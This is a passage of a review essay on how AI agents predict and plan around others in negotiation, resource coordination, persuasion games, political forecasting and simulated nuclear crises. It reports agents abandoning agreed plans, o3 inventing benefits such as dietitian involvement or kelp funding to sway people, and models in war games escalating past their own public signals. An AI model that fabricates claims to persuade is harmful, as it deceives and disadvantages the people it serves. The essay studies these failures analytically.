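| Uninformed, with plan | 0.667 | 0.414 | 0.095 | 5% |
| Informed, no plan | 0.725 | 0.440 | 0.053 | 13% |
| Informed, with plan | 0.696 | 0.463 | 0.058 | 20% |

Information made the deals more efficient, but the plans did not. DeepSeek-R1 showed no clear benefit from them either.

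One exchange shows how two sensible plans can conflict. The buyer decided to concede on the down payment to get more for the old car, and offered to put 15% down in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then planned to include the accessories to bring the allowance back to $5,000. Each side was offering something to get the other to concede on the trade-in allowance, and the seller's reply didn't mention the down payment.

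The planning template did not prompt the agent to estimate how likely the other side was to agree, or to plan for a refusal. This is somewhat like assumed compliance, because each package works only if the other side does its part. But the agent loses only one turn if the other side refuses a package, so the error does far less damage here than it would on a motorway.

### Agreeing on a plan and then dropping it

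*When Plans Collide*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, studies pairs of agents that draw on the same pool of resources for private projects. Each agent can work out the best joint plan by itself, but pairs consistently fail to reach it. Agents tell each other too little about what they need, and they settle on early, uninformed proposals instead of working out a plan together. Even after agreeing on a plan, they sometimes abandon it when it is time to act.

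*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) gives detailed results for a game that fits the same description. Two agents each have projects that need a certain mix of resources. For example, a project might need three wood and two stone and earn 50 points. In each of four rounds, each agent can send up to five messages, and then both place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders for any resource exceed the supply, neither earns anything that round. The researchers used only scenarios that every model had solved alone with full information.

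Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash were tested in 720 games. The agents ordered too much in 15.7% of rounds, and in 24.7% when their goals conflicted most. A language model reviewed the transcripts and judged that an agent had abandoned an agreement in 41.7% of the rounds with excessive orders. That figure is approximate, because the model's labels matched human ones only moderately well.

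Suppose there are 10 units of stone and two agents agree that one will take 6 and the other 4. If the first then orders 8, there is enough stone only if the second orders 2 or less, which it has no reason to do. Both end up with nothing. In some of the transcripts that Yao and colleagues read, an agent proposed a split, got its partner's consent, and then switched to an order that would earn it more. This is close to joint optimisation, because the new order succeeds only if the partner orders less than agreed. In other transcripts, the agent reasoned from scratch without mentioning the agreement, which looks more like forgetting than a wrong belief about the partner.

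When the researchers showed one pair of agents, Qwen and GPT-5 mini, all the details of each other's projects, the share of rounds with excessive orders fell from 12.3% to 8.1%. But the share with an abandoned agreement barely changed, from 14.8% to 13.8%, and the agents became more likely to repeat an unsuccessful allocation instead of renegotiating it.

These pairs found the best joint plan at least once in 81.7% of games. When their goals conflicted most, talking raised their score from 18.0% to 63.2% of the possible points. The three models were not the strongest of their time.

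### Models that bargain well

Stronger models can match trained people at bargaining. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), MBA students who had just taken a negotiation course bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5. In one exercise, the students sold a property and negotiated only the price. Across 68 completed deals, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus, which is the gap between the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest price the buyer would pay. Because the students were always the sellers, some of GPT-5's lead may come from its role as the buyer.

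The other exercise was a negotiation over a job offer with seven issues, and the students received extra coaching just before they began. They got 53.8% of the surplus, a lead too small to be statistically significant over 40 deals. GPT-5 also had help from added software that tracked what the other side seemed to want and set goals for each round.

The same software improved weaker models. In a different job negotiation, pairs of people achieved 87.4% of the highest possible joint value on average. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80.0% without the software and 90.3% with it, while GPT-5 achieved 96.0% without it. By contrast, the trade plans in the car sale didn't improve efficiency. One possible reason is that Zhu's software kept track of the other side throughout the negotiation, while the car agents had to fill in a new one-step plan every turn. But the models and tasks also differed,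 so the comparison can't show whether this explains the result.

In December 2025, Claude agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In the real run, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran simulated versions of the market in which some people's agent was a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their worse deals.

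Some employees told their agents to bargain hard. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices these employees had set, the instruction had no significant effect on what they earned, and it didn't help them buy for less. The market was a friendly one among colleagues, so tougher tactics might matter more among strangers.

### Asking for more than the other side will accept

The clearest case of overreaching comes from an MIT competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators that bargained with each other. One entry, "The Art of the Deal", was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the other agents routinely walked away, so it struggled to earn much. Its instructions covered how to divide the gains from a deal but left out the other side's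 option to refuse one.

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, analysed about 120,000 of the competition's negotiations, all between agents running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but got less from each one, while more dominant agents got more from the deals they made. This is the same trade-off as in the split of 100, where a larger share comes with a lower chance of agreement. The overall winner prepared for each negotiation by estimating the other side's priorities and setting its own walk-away point. It reached a deal 81% of the time and still claimed more value than most other agents.

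An agent can also overreach without being told to be ruthless. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes simulated markets for services such as repairs, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. In single encounters, GPT-5.1 sellers regularly set prices at which customers should expect to lose money, and the customers, also played by language models, stayed away.

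The sellers' pricing looks like assumed compliance, because their prices would be profitable only if customers came. But customers also avoided sellers with reasonable prices because they didn't trust them to be honest, so price can't fully explain why customers stayed away. When the agents met repeatedly, sellers quickly lowered their prices and customers came in. The sellers could apparently learn from refusals, but had no chance to in a single encounter.

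### Giving too much away

There is more evidence of excessive generosity. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People in the same scenario typically settled in the middle, at $230,000, but two of the four models typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire surplus. Sellers often revealed their lowest acceptable price early on, despite instructions not to.

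In further tests, Shah and colleagues gave one side a better alternative or less time pressure. Several models conceded more in the stronger position than in the weaker one. The researchers conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only small models, and Zhu's results with GPT-5 suggest the opposite.

Buying agents can weaken their bargaining position by not shopping around. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), they chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the conditions. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some conditions. A seller facing such agents has more reason to reply quickly than to offer a good price.

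Cautious offers can look like good predictions, because the other side usually accepts them. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people, two language models from 2024 and a purpose-built program in a trading game. Groups of three players exchanged coloured chips. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private, randomly drawn values for the other colours. The program, a Bayesian agent, kept a probability for every possible set of values the other players might have. It then chose the trade with the highest

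expected gain = probability that someone accepts × gain if they do

and ruled out any values that didn't fit the players' later decisions.

The Bayesian agents' offers often failed, yet their groups achieved 74 to 80% of the highest possible total gain. In the version with three kinds of chips, groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62% and groups of people 59%. GPT-4o's offers were more generous and usually succeeded. If we judged the agents only by how often other players accepted their offers, GPT-4o would seem to understand those players better than the Bayesian agents did.

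The Bayesian agents assumed that others accept any trade that leaves them even slightly better off, which is also the assumption behind offering 1 out of 100. It was true here because every group contained only one type of player, so Bayesian agents traded only with each other. They would lose this advantage against people. The people in the study tended to propose fairer trades and might well have refused the Bayesian agents' offers. To bargain well with them, the agents would need to keep their calculation but replace this assumption with one that fits human behaviour.

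Some deals leave both sides worse off than necessary. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of agents reached agreement 96.2% of the time, after about six turns on average. But only 0.7% of their agreements were Pareto-efficient, and the average deal wasted 20.5% of the available joint value. Both sides wanted the same thing on one issue, yet 76.6% of the deals failed to include it. People apparently miss shared preferences less often. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, cite an analysis of 32 earlier studies in which people did so in about one agreement in five.

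Yang and Nyarko used a language model to recover some of this lost value without having it bargain for either side. They recruited 344 people to negotiate the sale of a web domain in pairs. In half of the experiment, after a pair made a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised contract, which replaced the original only if both accepted it. The revisions seldom changed the price and mostly added other terms that suited both sides. At this stage, a buyer could safely admit to being in a hurry, because the seller could no longer use that to raise the price. Participants adopted the new contract 87% of the time.

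## Persuading someone whose knowledge and wishes are hidden

A persuader needs to know what the other person wants and already believes, and often the only way to find out is to ask. In the domain-name sales, GPT-4.1 found out what people wanted by asking them in private. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, rarely asked when it had to persuade people whose wishes it didn't know, but it often succeeded anyway.

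### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others and to use them to predict what people will do or to decide how to act. Most tests of this ability in language models cover only prediction. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, someone moves it to a box, and the model has to predict where Sally will look for it.

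Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict a partner's behaviour, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt to it. If a person can predict what a partner will do, we can usually assume that they will act on the prediction, but Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this of language models.

Their simplest test is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They asked each model to predict the opponent's moves, and measured how many points per round it lost compared with perfect play:

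| Player | Correct predictions | Loss per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |

Llama 2 70B predicted nearly every move but did hardly better than random play, which would lose 1 point per round. Mixing the three moves evenly is the game's Nash equilibrium and is safe against a strong opponent, but it gives up a sure win against one that has just played Rock forty times in a row.

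Better predictions would not have fixed this. When the researchers told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, what the opponent's next move would be, it still lost 0.24 points per round, nearly three times as much as the learning program, which had to work everything out from experience.

A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 did much better against these fixed opponents, losing only 0.07 points per round, even though its stated predictions were right only 64% of the time. But it did badly in two of three games against tit-for-tat partners, whose moves depend on what the other player has just done. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The model correctly predicted 89% of its partner's moves there and still lost 4.8 points per round, compared with 0.25 for the learning program. Against a partner who reacts,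 a player has to consider how each move will change the partner's later moves, as well as predict the next one.

All of these models are old and most are small. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still reports that models don't consistently act on their predictions about others. *Readable Minds* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. In long poker sessions, language-model agents gradually learned how their opponents played and exploited particular ones, though only if they had persistent memory.

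### A game of telling half the truth

A persuader has to work out what would change someone's mind, not just adapt to what they do. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested this with a game in which a persuader has eight messages to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things. The persuader knows all nine of these effects, but the target knows only five.

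One of the published games is about AI policy, and o3 has to get the target to choose proposal A. The researchers assigned this target unusual tastes: it dislikes safety and control, development speed, and public trust. A decrease in any of these therefore scores 1 for the target and an increase scores −1. The table is a reconstruction that fits the target's replies:

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Score at first | Score after two key facts | Score with all facts |
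|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | decreases (hidden) | increases (hidden) | increases | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | increases | decreases (hidden) | no effect | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | increases | increases (hidden) | decreases | 0 | −1 | −1 |

At first, the target prefers C. If the persuader reveals that A decreases safety, A rises to 0 and ties with C, but the target keeps its earlier choice in a tie. So the persuader must also reveal that C increases speed, which lowers C to −1 and leaves A ahead. The persuader should then stop, because the other two hidden facts lower A or raise B, and a target who knew everything would choose B.

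Revealing facts at random rarely works. If a persuader makes n random picks from the nine facts, with repeats allowed, the chance of avoiding both harmful facts is (7/9)ⁿ. If the persuader avoids them, the chance of revealing both key facts is 1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ. The chance of doing both is the product of these, which is at most 7.5%, when n is 6.

The persuader can see what the target knows and values in one condition, but has to ask in the other. In a game from the second condition, o3 opened by saying that A would speed up progress and raise trust, both of which the target disliked, and that B would slow development. This message revealed both facts that hurt its case, and after that no true statement could have made A the target's best option. o3 didn't ask about the target's preferences until its fourth message, where it guessed that the target liked speed and trust. It later argued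 for A with made-up effect sizes, including a "10-point" change in safety, which the target ignored.

### Results with a bot and with people

The target in that game was a bot that chose strictly by its assigned values, answered questions truthfully and never volunteered information. Moore and colleagues used this bot in their first experiment, in which o3 played about 200 games in each condition. They compared these with a similar number of games from their earlier study, played by 124 people.

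In the second experiment, with 152 participants, human targets played the bot's part with assigned values. In the third, with 79 participants, the targets kept their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The persuaders succeeded this often:

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Shown | 22% | 65% |
| Bot | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
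| Person with assigned values | Shown | 35% (62 games) | 66% (35 games) |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 34% (44 games) | 51% (43 games) |
| Person with own values | Shown | 54% (48 games) | 94% (18 games) |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 37% (57 games) | 43% (23 games) |

With the bot, o3 could usually work out which facts to reveal when it was shown the target's knowledge and values. When it had to discover them, it did no better than chance. It asked an average of 4.7 questions per game and revealed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts.

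The team's earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), suggests that this weakness depends partly on how the task is presented. It found the same large gap between the two conditions for o1-preview, an older OpenAI model. But when o1-preview chose from a menu of moves instead of conversing freely, and the menu explicitly included asking about the target's knowledge and values, it succeeded in 16 of 20 games where these were hidden. A simple hint that it might ask questions didn't help. Models without built-in reasoning asked more questions when prompted, in some cases every time, but won no more often, so they apparently couldn't use the answers.

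The bot is also a strange conversation partner because it never volunteers anything. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3's poor result could come from a mismatch with such a partner, or from limited planning or memory, rather than from a poor understanding of minds. People did better with the same bot but still failed in about seven games out of ten.

With human targets, o3 was ahead in all four comparisons, but its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the target's knowledge and values. The samples are small, and the 94% is 17 games out of 18. The researchers also excluded every completed game in which the target's first choice didn't match their values, which removed half of the games with assigned values and 61% of those with people's own values. When those games are included, o3's lead over human persuaders in the hidden condition with people's own values is also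 significant (p = .007). So o3 may well be the better persuader in that condition, but the main analysis isn't enough to establish it.

### Why people changed their minds

Moore and colleagues checked what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts as the human targets. In the hidden condition with assigned values, o3 persuaded 51% of people, but its messages would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. Human persuaders persuaded 34% of people, and their messages would also have persuaded the bot 2% of the time.

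Some of the difference comes from ties. In 20% of the games with assigned values, the person and the bot would have chosen differently between options that looked equally good. The bot sticks with its first choice in a tie, while a person may go along with whoever is asking. In another 19%, the person chose a better option than the bot would have, and the bot almost never did better than the person, so these targets weren't simply making mistakes.

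People also volunteered information to persuaders that the bot would have revealed only when asked. This probably helped o3, which asked only 0.4 questions per game in the hidden condition with assigned values. But if o3 had used this information to pick the right facts, those facts should have persuaded the bot too.

In two of the published conversations, o3 also tried to persuade its target by making things up. In a game about school lunches, it said that dietitians had helped to draft the plan o3 preferred. In one about ocean energy, it claimed that 2% of project revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. Neither claim was in the researchers' material, which lists only whether each proposal increases, decreases or doesn't affect the things at stake. The target in the lunch game wasn't persuaded, but the one in the ocean game chose o3's proposal. Two conversations are too few to tell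 how often o3 made things up or how much it helped, but a persuader who can invent a benefit has less need to find out which real ones matter to the listener.

Moore and colleagues also suggest that o3 may have persuaded people by giving them a lot of information, but their own figures don't support this well. The number of facts a persuader revealed did not significantly predict success with human targets. In the games with assigned values, longer messages were associated with less success after accounting for who the persuader was.

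### What it costs to skip the questions

o3 made a slightly different mistake from assumed compliance. In the AI policy game, it didn't take the target's agreement for granted so much as assume that the target wanted what most people want. It also differs from the bargaining agents in the car sale, which knew the other side's priorities and failed to use them. But the result is similar, because the plan suits an imagined counterpart and may not suit the real one.

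With human targets, this mistake lowers the planner's success rate surprisingly little. Suppose some targets are as strict as the bot and the rest are like the people with assigned values. Based on the success rates from the hidden condition, o3 would succeed 46.5% of the time if one target in ten were strict, compared with 51% if none were. Human persuaders would overtake o3 only if more than about 42% of targets were strict. These rates come from different experiments with small samples, so the exact threshold is unreliable, but a planner could clearly do well on average without learning what anyone wants.

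The mistake therefore hurts the planner less and is harder to see. Someone who judged persuaders by their success rate would pick o3 and might conclude that it understands people well. The problem showed up with the bot because the bot responded only to relevant facts. It might also show up with a buyer who checks every claim, or a software agent that compares products by fixed criteria. Moore and colleagues expect people to be better than o3 at persuading targets who think carefully, but they haven't tested this.

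The person being persuaded may still be worse off because of the mistake. In the games with assigned values, the persuader's proposal was never the one the target would have chosen with all the facts. Targets could earn a $1 bonus for choosing the best proposal in a game, and their bonuses averaged 9 cents. Human persuaders had the same incentive to withhold facts, so this isn't unique to o3. But a high rate of agreement would be a poor sign of success for an assistant that is supposed to serve the person it is talking to.

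### Models newer than o3

Nobody seems to have published results for this game with a model newer than o3, which is now well behind the best models. The closest evidence comes from *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models could give characters particular beliefs without talking them into anything. For example, a model can make Anne believe that a clock is still in the kitchen by sending her out of the room before moving it.

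GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 such tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. The researchers also asked it questions about stories in which the same beliefs arose. On tasks involving false beliefs, it succeeded 82% of the time when it had answered the matching questions correctly and 73% of the time when it hadn't. Its answers were therefore a poor guide to what it could do, as with the reasoning model that played Rock, Paper, Scissors better than it predicted.

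This is progress in planning around what others will believe, but the task leaves out most of what made the persuasion game hard. The model doesn't have to discover anyone's wishes. The characters also go wherever the model sends them, so the test can't show what GPT-5 would do if Anne refused to leave the kitchen.

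## Forecasting whether leaders will do what they say

Unlike a persuader, who can ask people what they want, someone planning around a government or a trade union often has only its public statements. Leaders make many of these statements to put pressure on somebody else. A union president who threatens a strike may have decided to hold one, or may be trying to get an offer that makes it unnecessary. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, found that even the best AI agent they tested sometimes mistook this kind of pressure for a decision to act.

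### A test with a frozen archive

Liptay and colleagues work at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts. Their test, Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), has 1,417 yes-or-no questions about the last months of 2025, mostly on politics, regulation, economics and the courts. FutureSearch saved about 10,000 web pages for each question at the time, and the agents could search only those pages. This lets researchers ask an agent the same questions months later and score its answers immediately. Liptay and colleagues used only models whose training data ended before October 2025, because a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, seemed to have information about later events.

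The archive contains nothing from after the forecast date, but a little information about later events may still leak in. The search tool takes its ranking from a live Google search and then removes every page that isn't in the archive. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) points out that a page that later events made prominent can therefore rise to the top of the results.

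Liptay and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. FutureSearch reports that 27% of the questions resolved yes, so always answering 27% would score about 0.20. The agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.131, compared with 0.143 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.151 for GPT-5.4 and 0.165 for Grok 4.20.

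The researchers also built a stronger forecaster, using techniques such as averaging several runs and correcting for known biases. On 1,367 of the questions, it scored 0.119 and the Opus agent scored 0.130. For scale, a forecaster who is always 10 percentage points away from the true probability scores 0.01 worse than one who knows it exactly.

### The Opus agent's worst forecasts

Expert human forecasters then read 130 of the Opus agent's worst forecasts and found significant strategic errors in 24 of them, but judged most of the 130 to be high quality. A good forecast can still score badly, because an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five.

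Some of the errors concerned forecasting technique. For example, the agent would argue that an extreme outcome was unlikely and then lower the probability of a milder one that would also have counted as a yes. In most of the others, the agent misjudged whether political and business leaders would follow through on their stated positions, or it missed their main incentives. Liptay and colleagues don't say how many errors of each type there were. The experts also didn't read the other 1,287 forecasts, some of which may have been right for the wrong reasons, so the audit can't show how common these errors are.

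Knowing that a strike didn't happen makes it easier to see why it was never likely. To guard against this, the researchers picked about half of the 130 forecasts by taking the questions where the Opus agent did worst relative to the combined forecaster, which didn't know the outcomes either. They also ran the agent again and kept only the errors it made both times.

This makes it much more likely that a better forecast was possible at the time, but it doesn't remove hindsight completely. When two forecasters disagree, the outcome determines which one looks foolish, and this half of the sample includes only questions where the outcome went against the Opus agent. The combined forecaster's better record over all the questions is a reason to side with it in general, but not in every case.

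### A strike threat in Nigeria

On 13 October 2025, Nigeria's Academic Staff Union of Universities began a two-week warning strike. The forecasting question was whether the union would declare a new nationwide strike, lasting at least a week, between 15 October and the end of the year. The Opus agent put the chance at 72% in one run and 75% in a second. The combined forecaster put it at 30%. The union suspended the warning strike on 22 October and gave the government a month. In December the two sides signed an agreement that included a 40% pay rise, and no new strike took place.

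The agent relied mainly on the union's announced plan of an ultimatum, then a warning strike, then an indefinite one. It also relied on the union president's statement that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". At the same press conference, the president said the union would meet after the warning strike "to decide when to begin". Liptay and colleagues regard this as an explicit hedge, which the agent found but left out of its final analysis. Taken literally, though, the president's remark leaves only the date undecided.

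The better reasons for doubt were that the two sides had made progress on five of the union's seven demands, and that the union usually gives the government several weeks' grace after suspending a warning strike. The agent mentioned the progress but gave it little weight, and it never considered the grace period. Still, 72% wasn't an absurd forecast, since according to the agent's research, most recent warning strikes had led to indefinite ones and many branches had just voted to continue.

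The agent gave too little thought to how the government would respond to the threat. Suppose the union strikes 85% of the time if the government makes no serious offer, and 10% of the time if it does. If the chance of a serious offer is 70%, the chance of a strike is

0.3 × 85% + 0.7 × 10% = 32.5%

For a strike to be 72% likely, a serious offer would have to be only about 17% likely. A forecaster can believe everything the union president says and still expect no strike, because the union has no reason to strike if its threat has already produced a serious offer.

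FutureSearch's *AI takes people at their word* describes two cases in which the agent took a refusal as final. In October 2025, President Trump broke off diplomatic contact with Venezuela, and the agent gave a 10% chance that either government would confirm direct contact by the end of the year. Trump phoned President Maduro in November, and both men confirmed the call. In the other case, the speaker of Lebanon's parliament had declared that a US-led initiative for talks with Israel had "collapsed", and the agent gave direct negotiations a 3% chance. On 3 December, the two countries added civilian negotiators to their existing military meetings. FutureSearch argues that people easily recognise such statements as bargaining tactics, but it cites no forecasts that people made on these questions in advance.

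### A missed motive in Brazil

In 2025, Brazil's lower house had repeatedly scheduled votes on a bill to promote a circular economy, in which materials are reused and recycled, but had never held one. The Opus agent gave the house a 30% chance of approving it between mid-October and the end of the year, while the combined forecaster gave 70%. The house approved the bill on 29 October, 12 days before COP30, the UN climate summit, opened in Brazil.

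The agent's 17 searches focused on the bill's number and its progress through the house. None of them mentioned the summit, and the agent never looked into why the government might suddenly want the bill passed. Better searches would have solved only part of the problem. In a second run, the agent came across the summit and still gave the bill only a 35% chance.

The agent was too sceptical of the Brazilian government's statements about the bill. The finance minister had called it a government priority, and in September the government, the opposition and industry had announced an agreement on how to move it forward. The agent knew about both, but gave more weight to the long history of delays. With the Nigerian union, it had been too ready to believe what it was told. In both cases, it needed to ask what the leaders would gain by doing what they said.

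FutureSearch's *Claude can miss the motives of politicians* gives two more examples, one more convincing than the other. California had passed a law making it a crime for federal officers to wear masks on duty there from 1 January 2026. The agent gave only a 25% chance that the US Justice Department would challenge the law in court before the end of 2025, because the government might ignore it instead. But ignoring the law would have exposed individual officers to prosecution from 1 January, so the department had a clear reason to sue before then.

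The agent also gave a 25% chance that the US transport department would announce a round of road-safety grants by the end of the year. The department announced $982 million in grants on 23 December. FutureSearch says officials had held the grants back to make one large announcement with Trump's name on it. Its main evidence is the headline of that announcement, which no forecaster could have read beforehand.

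### Forecasting agents in late 2026

The successor benchmark, BTF-3, has 2,386 questions posed in April and May 2026, of which 2,015 are yes-or-no. On these, FutureSearch reports Brier scores of 0.116 for Claude Opus 5, 0.130 for Claude Opus 4.8, and 0.137 for GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting. FutureSearch's own combined forecaster scored 0.112. The scores aren't directly comparable with those from BTF-2 because the questions differ, but the combined forecaster's lead over the best single agent shrank from 0.011 on BTF-2 to 0.004 on BTF-3.

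These scores don't show whether Opus 5 still mistakes threats for decisions. FutureSearch examined the questions on which Opus 5 beat the other agents by the most, and in most of them Opus 5 had correctly doubted that something would happen before a deadline. The same habit would have improved the Nigeria forecast but worsened the Brazil one.

*Forecasting accuracy scales with research*, a FutureSearch analysis from August 2026, argues that the agents now differ mainly in which facts they find. Given the same findings, their forecasts are similarly well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In a comparison on 32 questions, 23.7% of the decisive facts appeared only in Opus 5's research and 7.5% only in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Missing facts could explain the first Brazilian forecast but not the Nigerian one, because the agent that made the Nigerian forecast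 had read about the progress in the talks.

Wang and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026. On the 54 questions linked to Polymarket, a betting site whose prices serve as forecasts, the leading agents did about as well as the market. On roughly a quarter of all the questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%. Even a forecaster who correctly gave every event a 25% chance would do worse than that constant forecast on about a quarter of the questions.

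Wang and colleagues traced some of the failures to agents that trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements. An agent that learned from the Nigerian case to distrust whatever leaders announce would probably make this mistake more often.

It is unclear how these systems compare with the best human forecasters. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that professional forecasters beat every bot in earlier seasons of the live tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting site. On another live test, FutureSearch's own bot scored higher than the median "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional forecasting record.

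### Simulated nuclear crises

None of these agents had to act on their forecasts. The language models in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) did, while playing the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, and each model played one of these against a copy of itself. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal of what it would do and an actual action. The action didn't have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

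Each forecast named one action and a level of confidence, so it was a point prediction. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions, but Payne gave each action a value from −95 to 1,000 and used these to measure the forecasts:

| Model | Average error | Average bias | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
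|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

Payne calls the models generally accurate, but this is hard to judge because the scale's steps are uneven. A formal protest scores 3 points and a border incursion 50, so a model that predicted a protest and faced an incursion was still within 50 points. Between 250 and 950, even neighbouring actions are 100 to 150 points apart. Some errors were unavoidable, because in 46 turns a simulated accident pushed a side's action one to three steps higher than the side had chosen.

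The worst misjudgements came in games with a deadline. In one, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had recently made a nuclear threat without following through, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking. Claude predicted a demonstration explosion at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities and went on to win. Claude had relied on its opponent's past restraint, much as the Opus agent relied on the Brazilian bill's past delays, even though the deadline gave GPT-5.2 a strong reason to act differently.

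GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline and won six of eight when there was one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. In one storyline, the players were told that defeat would mean the end of their government and that they had to consider all options.

The models' public signals were also least reliable when the stakes were high. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. In the middle range, which included nuclear threats and limited nuclear strikes, 70% of the time it went further than it had signalled. An opponent that learned to trust Claude's signals early in a game would often have underestimated how far it would go later.

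Threats seldom made the other side back down. After 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), the opponent de-escalated on the next turn 27% of the time. After 268 actions at the nuclear level, some of which were only signalling, it did so 25% of the time. For actual nuclear strikes, Payne gives two different figures, 18% and 14% (4 of 28). A model that planned on its threats working would usually have been wrong. In one game, GPT-5.2 predicted that nuclear signalling would show resolve "without triggering immediate response", but Claude escalated immediately.

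These rates probably understate how well threats worked. If one side threatens to retaliate against a nuclear strike and the other keeps fighting with conventional weapons, the threat may have succeeded, but Payne counts it as a failure because the fighting didn't decrease. GPT-5.2 also made 241 of the 285 threats, and it often failed to back them up. The rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, so a player who backed down usually lost territory.

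## Advice computed as if everyone will follow it

The language models in the nuclear games carried out their own side's moves, but when a system only gives advice, other people have to act on it. A hospital's software may recommend a drug, but a doctor has to prescribe it and a patient has to take it. The software can influence these decisions but can't control them.

AI planners that advise people usually calculate their advice as if people will always follow it. The standard tool is the *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads to each next state, and the reward at every step. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. To find the best policy, the planner adds the immediate reward of each action to the value of the states it may lead to, assuming that the best action will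 be taken in those states too. That assumption is correct for a robot that carries out its own plan, but a person may not follow tomorrow's advice, and the value of today's advice depends on whether they do.

### How partial adherence changes the best advice

The *adherence rate*, θ, is the probability that a person follows a recommendation. In long-term treatment for chronic illness it can be as low as 50%, according to a World Health Organization report cited by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*. In their model, a person follows the system's policy, π_alg, with probability θ and otherwise sticks to their usual practice, π_base. The policy that results is a mixture of the two:

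π_eff = θ π_alg + (1 − θ) π_base

The system should therefore look for the advice that gives the best π_eff. This is no harder than ordinary planning, because the planner can build the chance of deviation into each action's outcome probabilities and rewards, then solve the problem as usual.

Suppose treating a patient now is worth 60. Delaying treatment is worth 100 if the patient follows the next instruction, such as coming back for a test in two weeks, and −50 if they don't. If a patient who has delayed follows that instruction with probability θ, the average result is 100θ − 50(1 − θ) = 150θ − 50. This is more than 60 only if θ exceeds 110/150, or about 73%.

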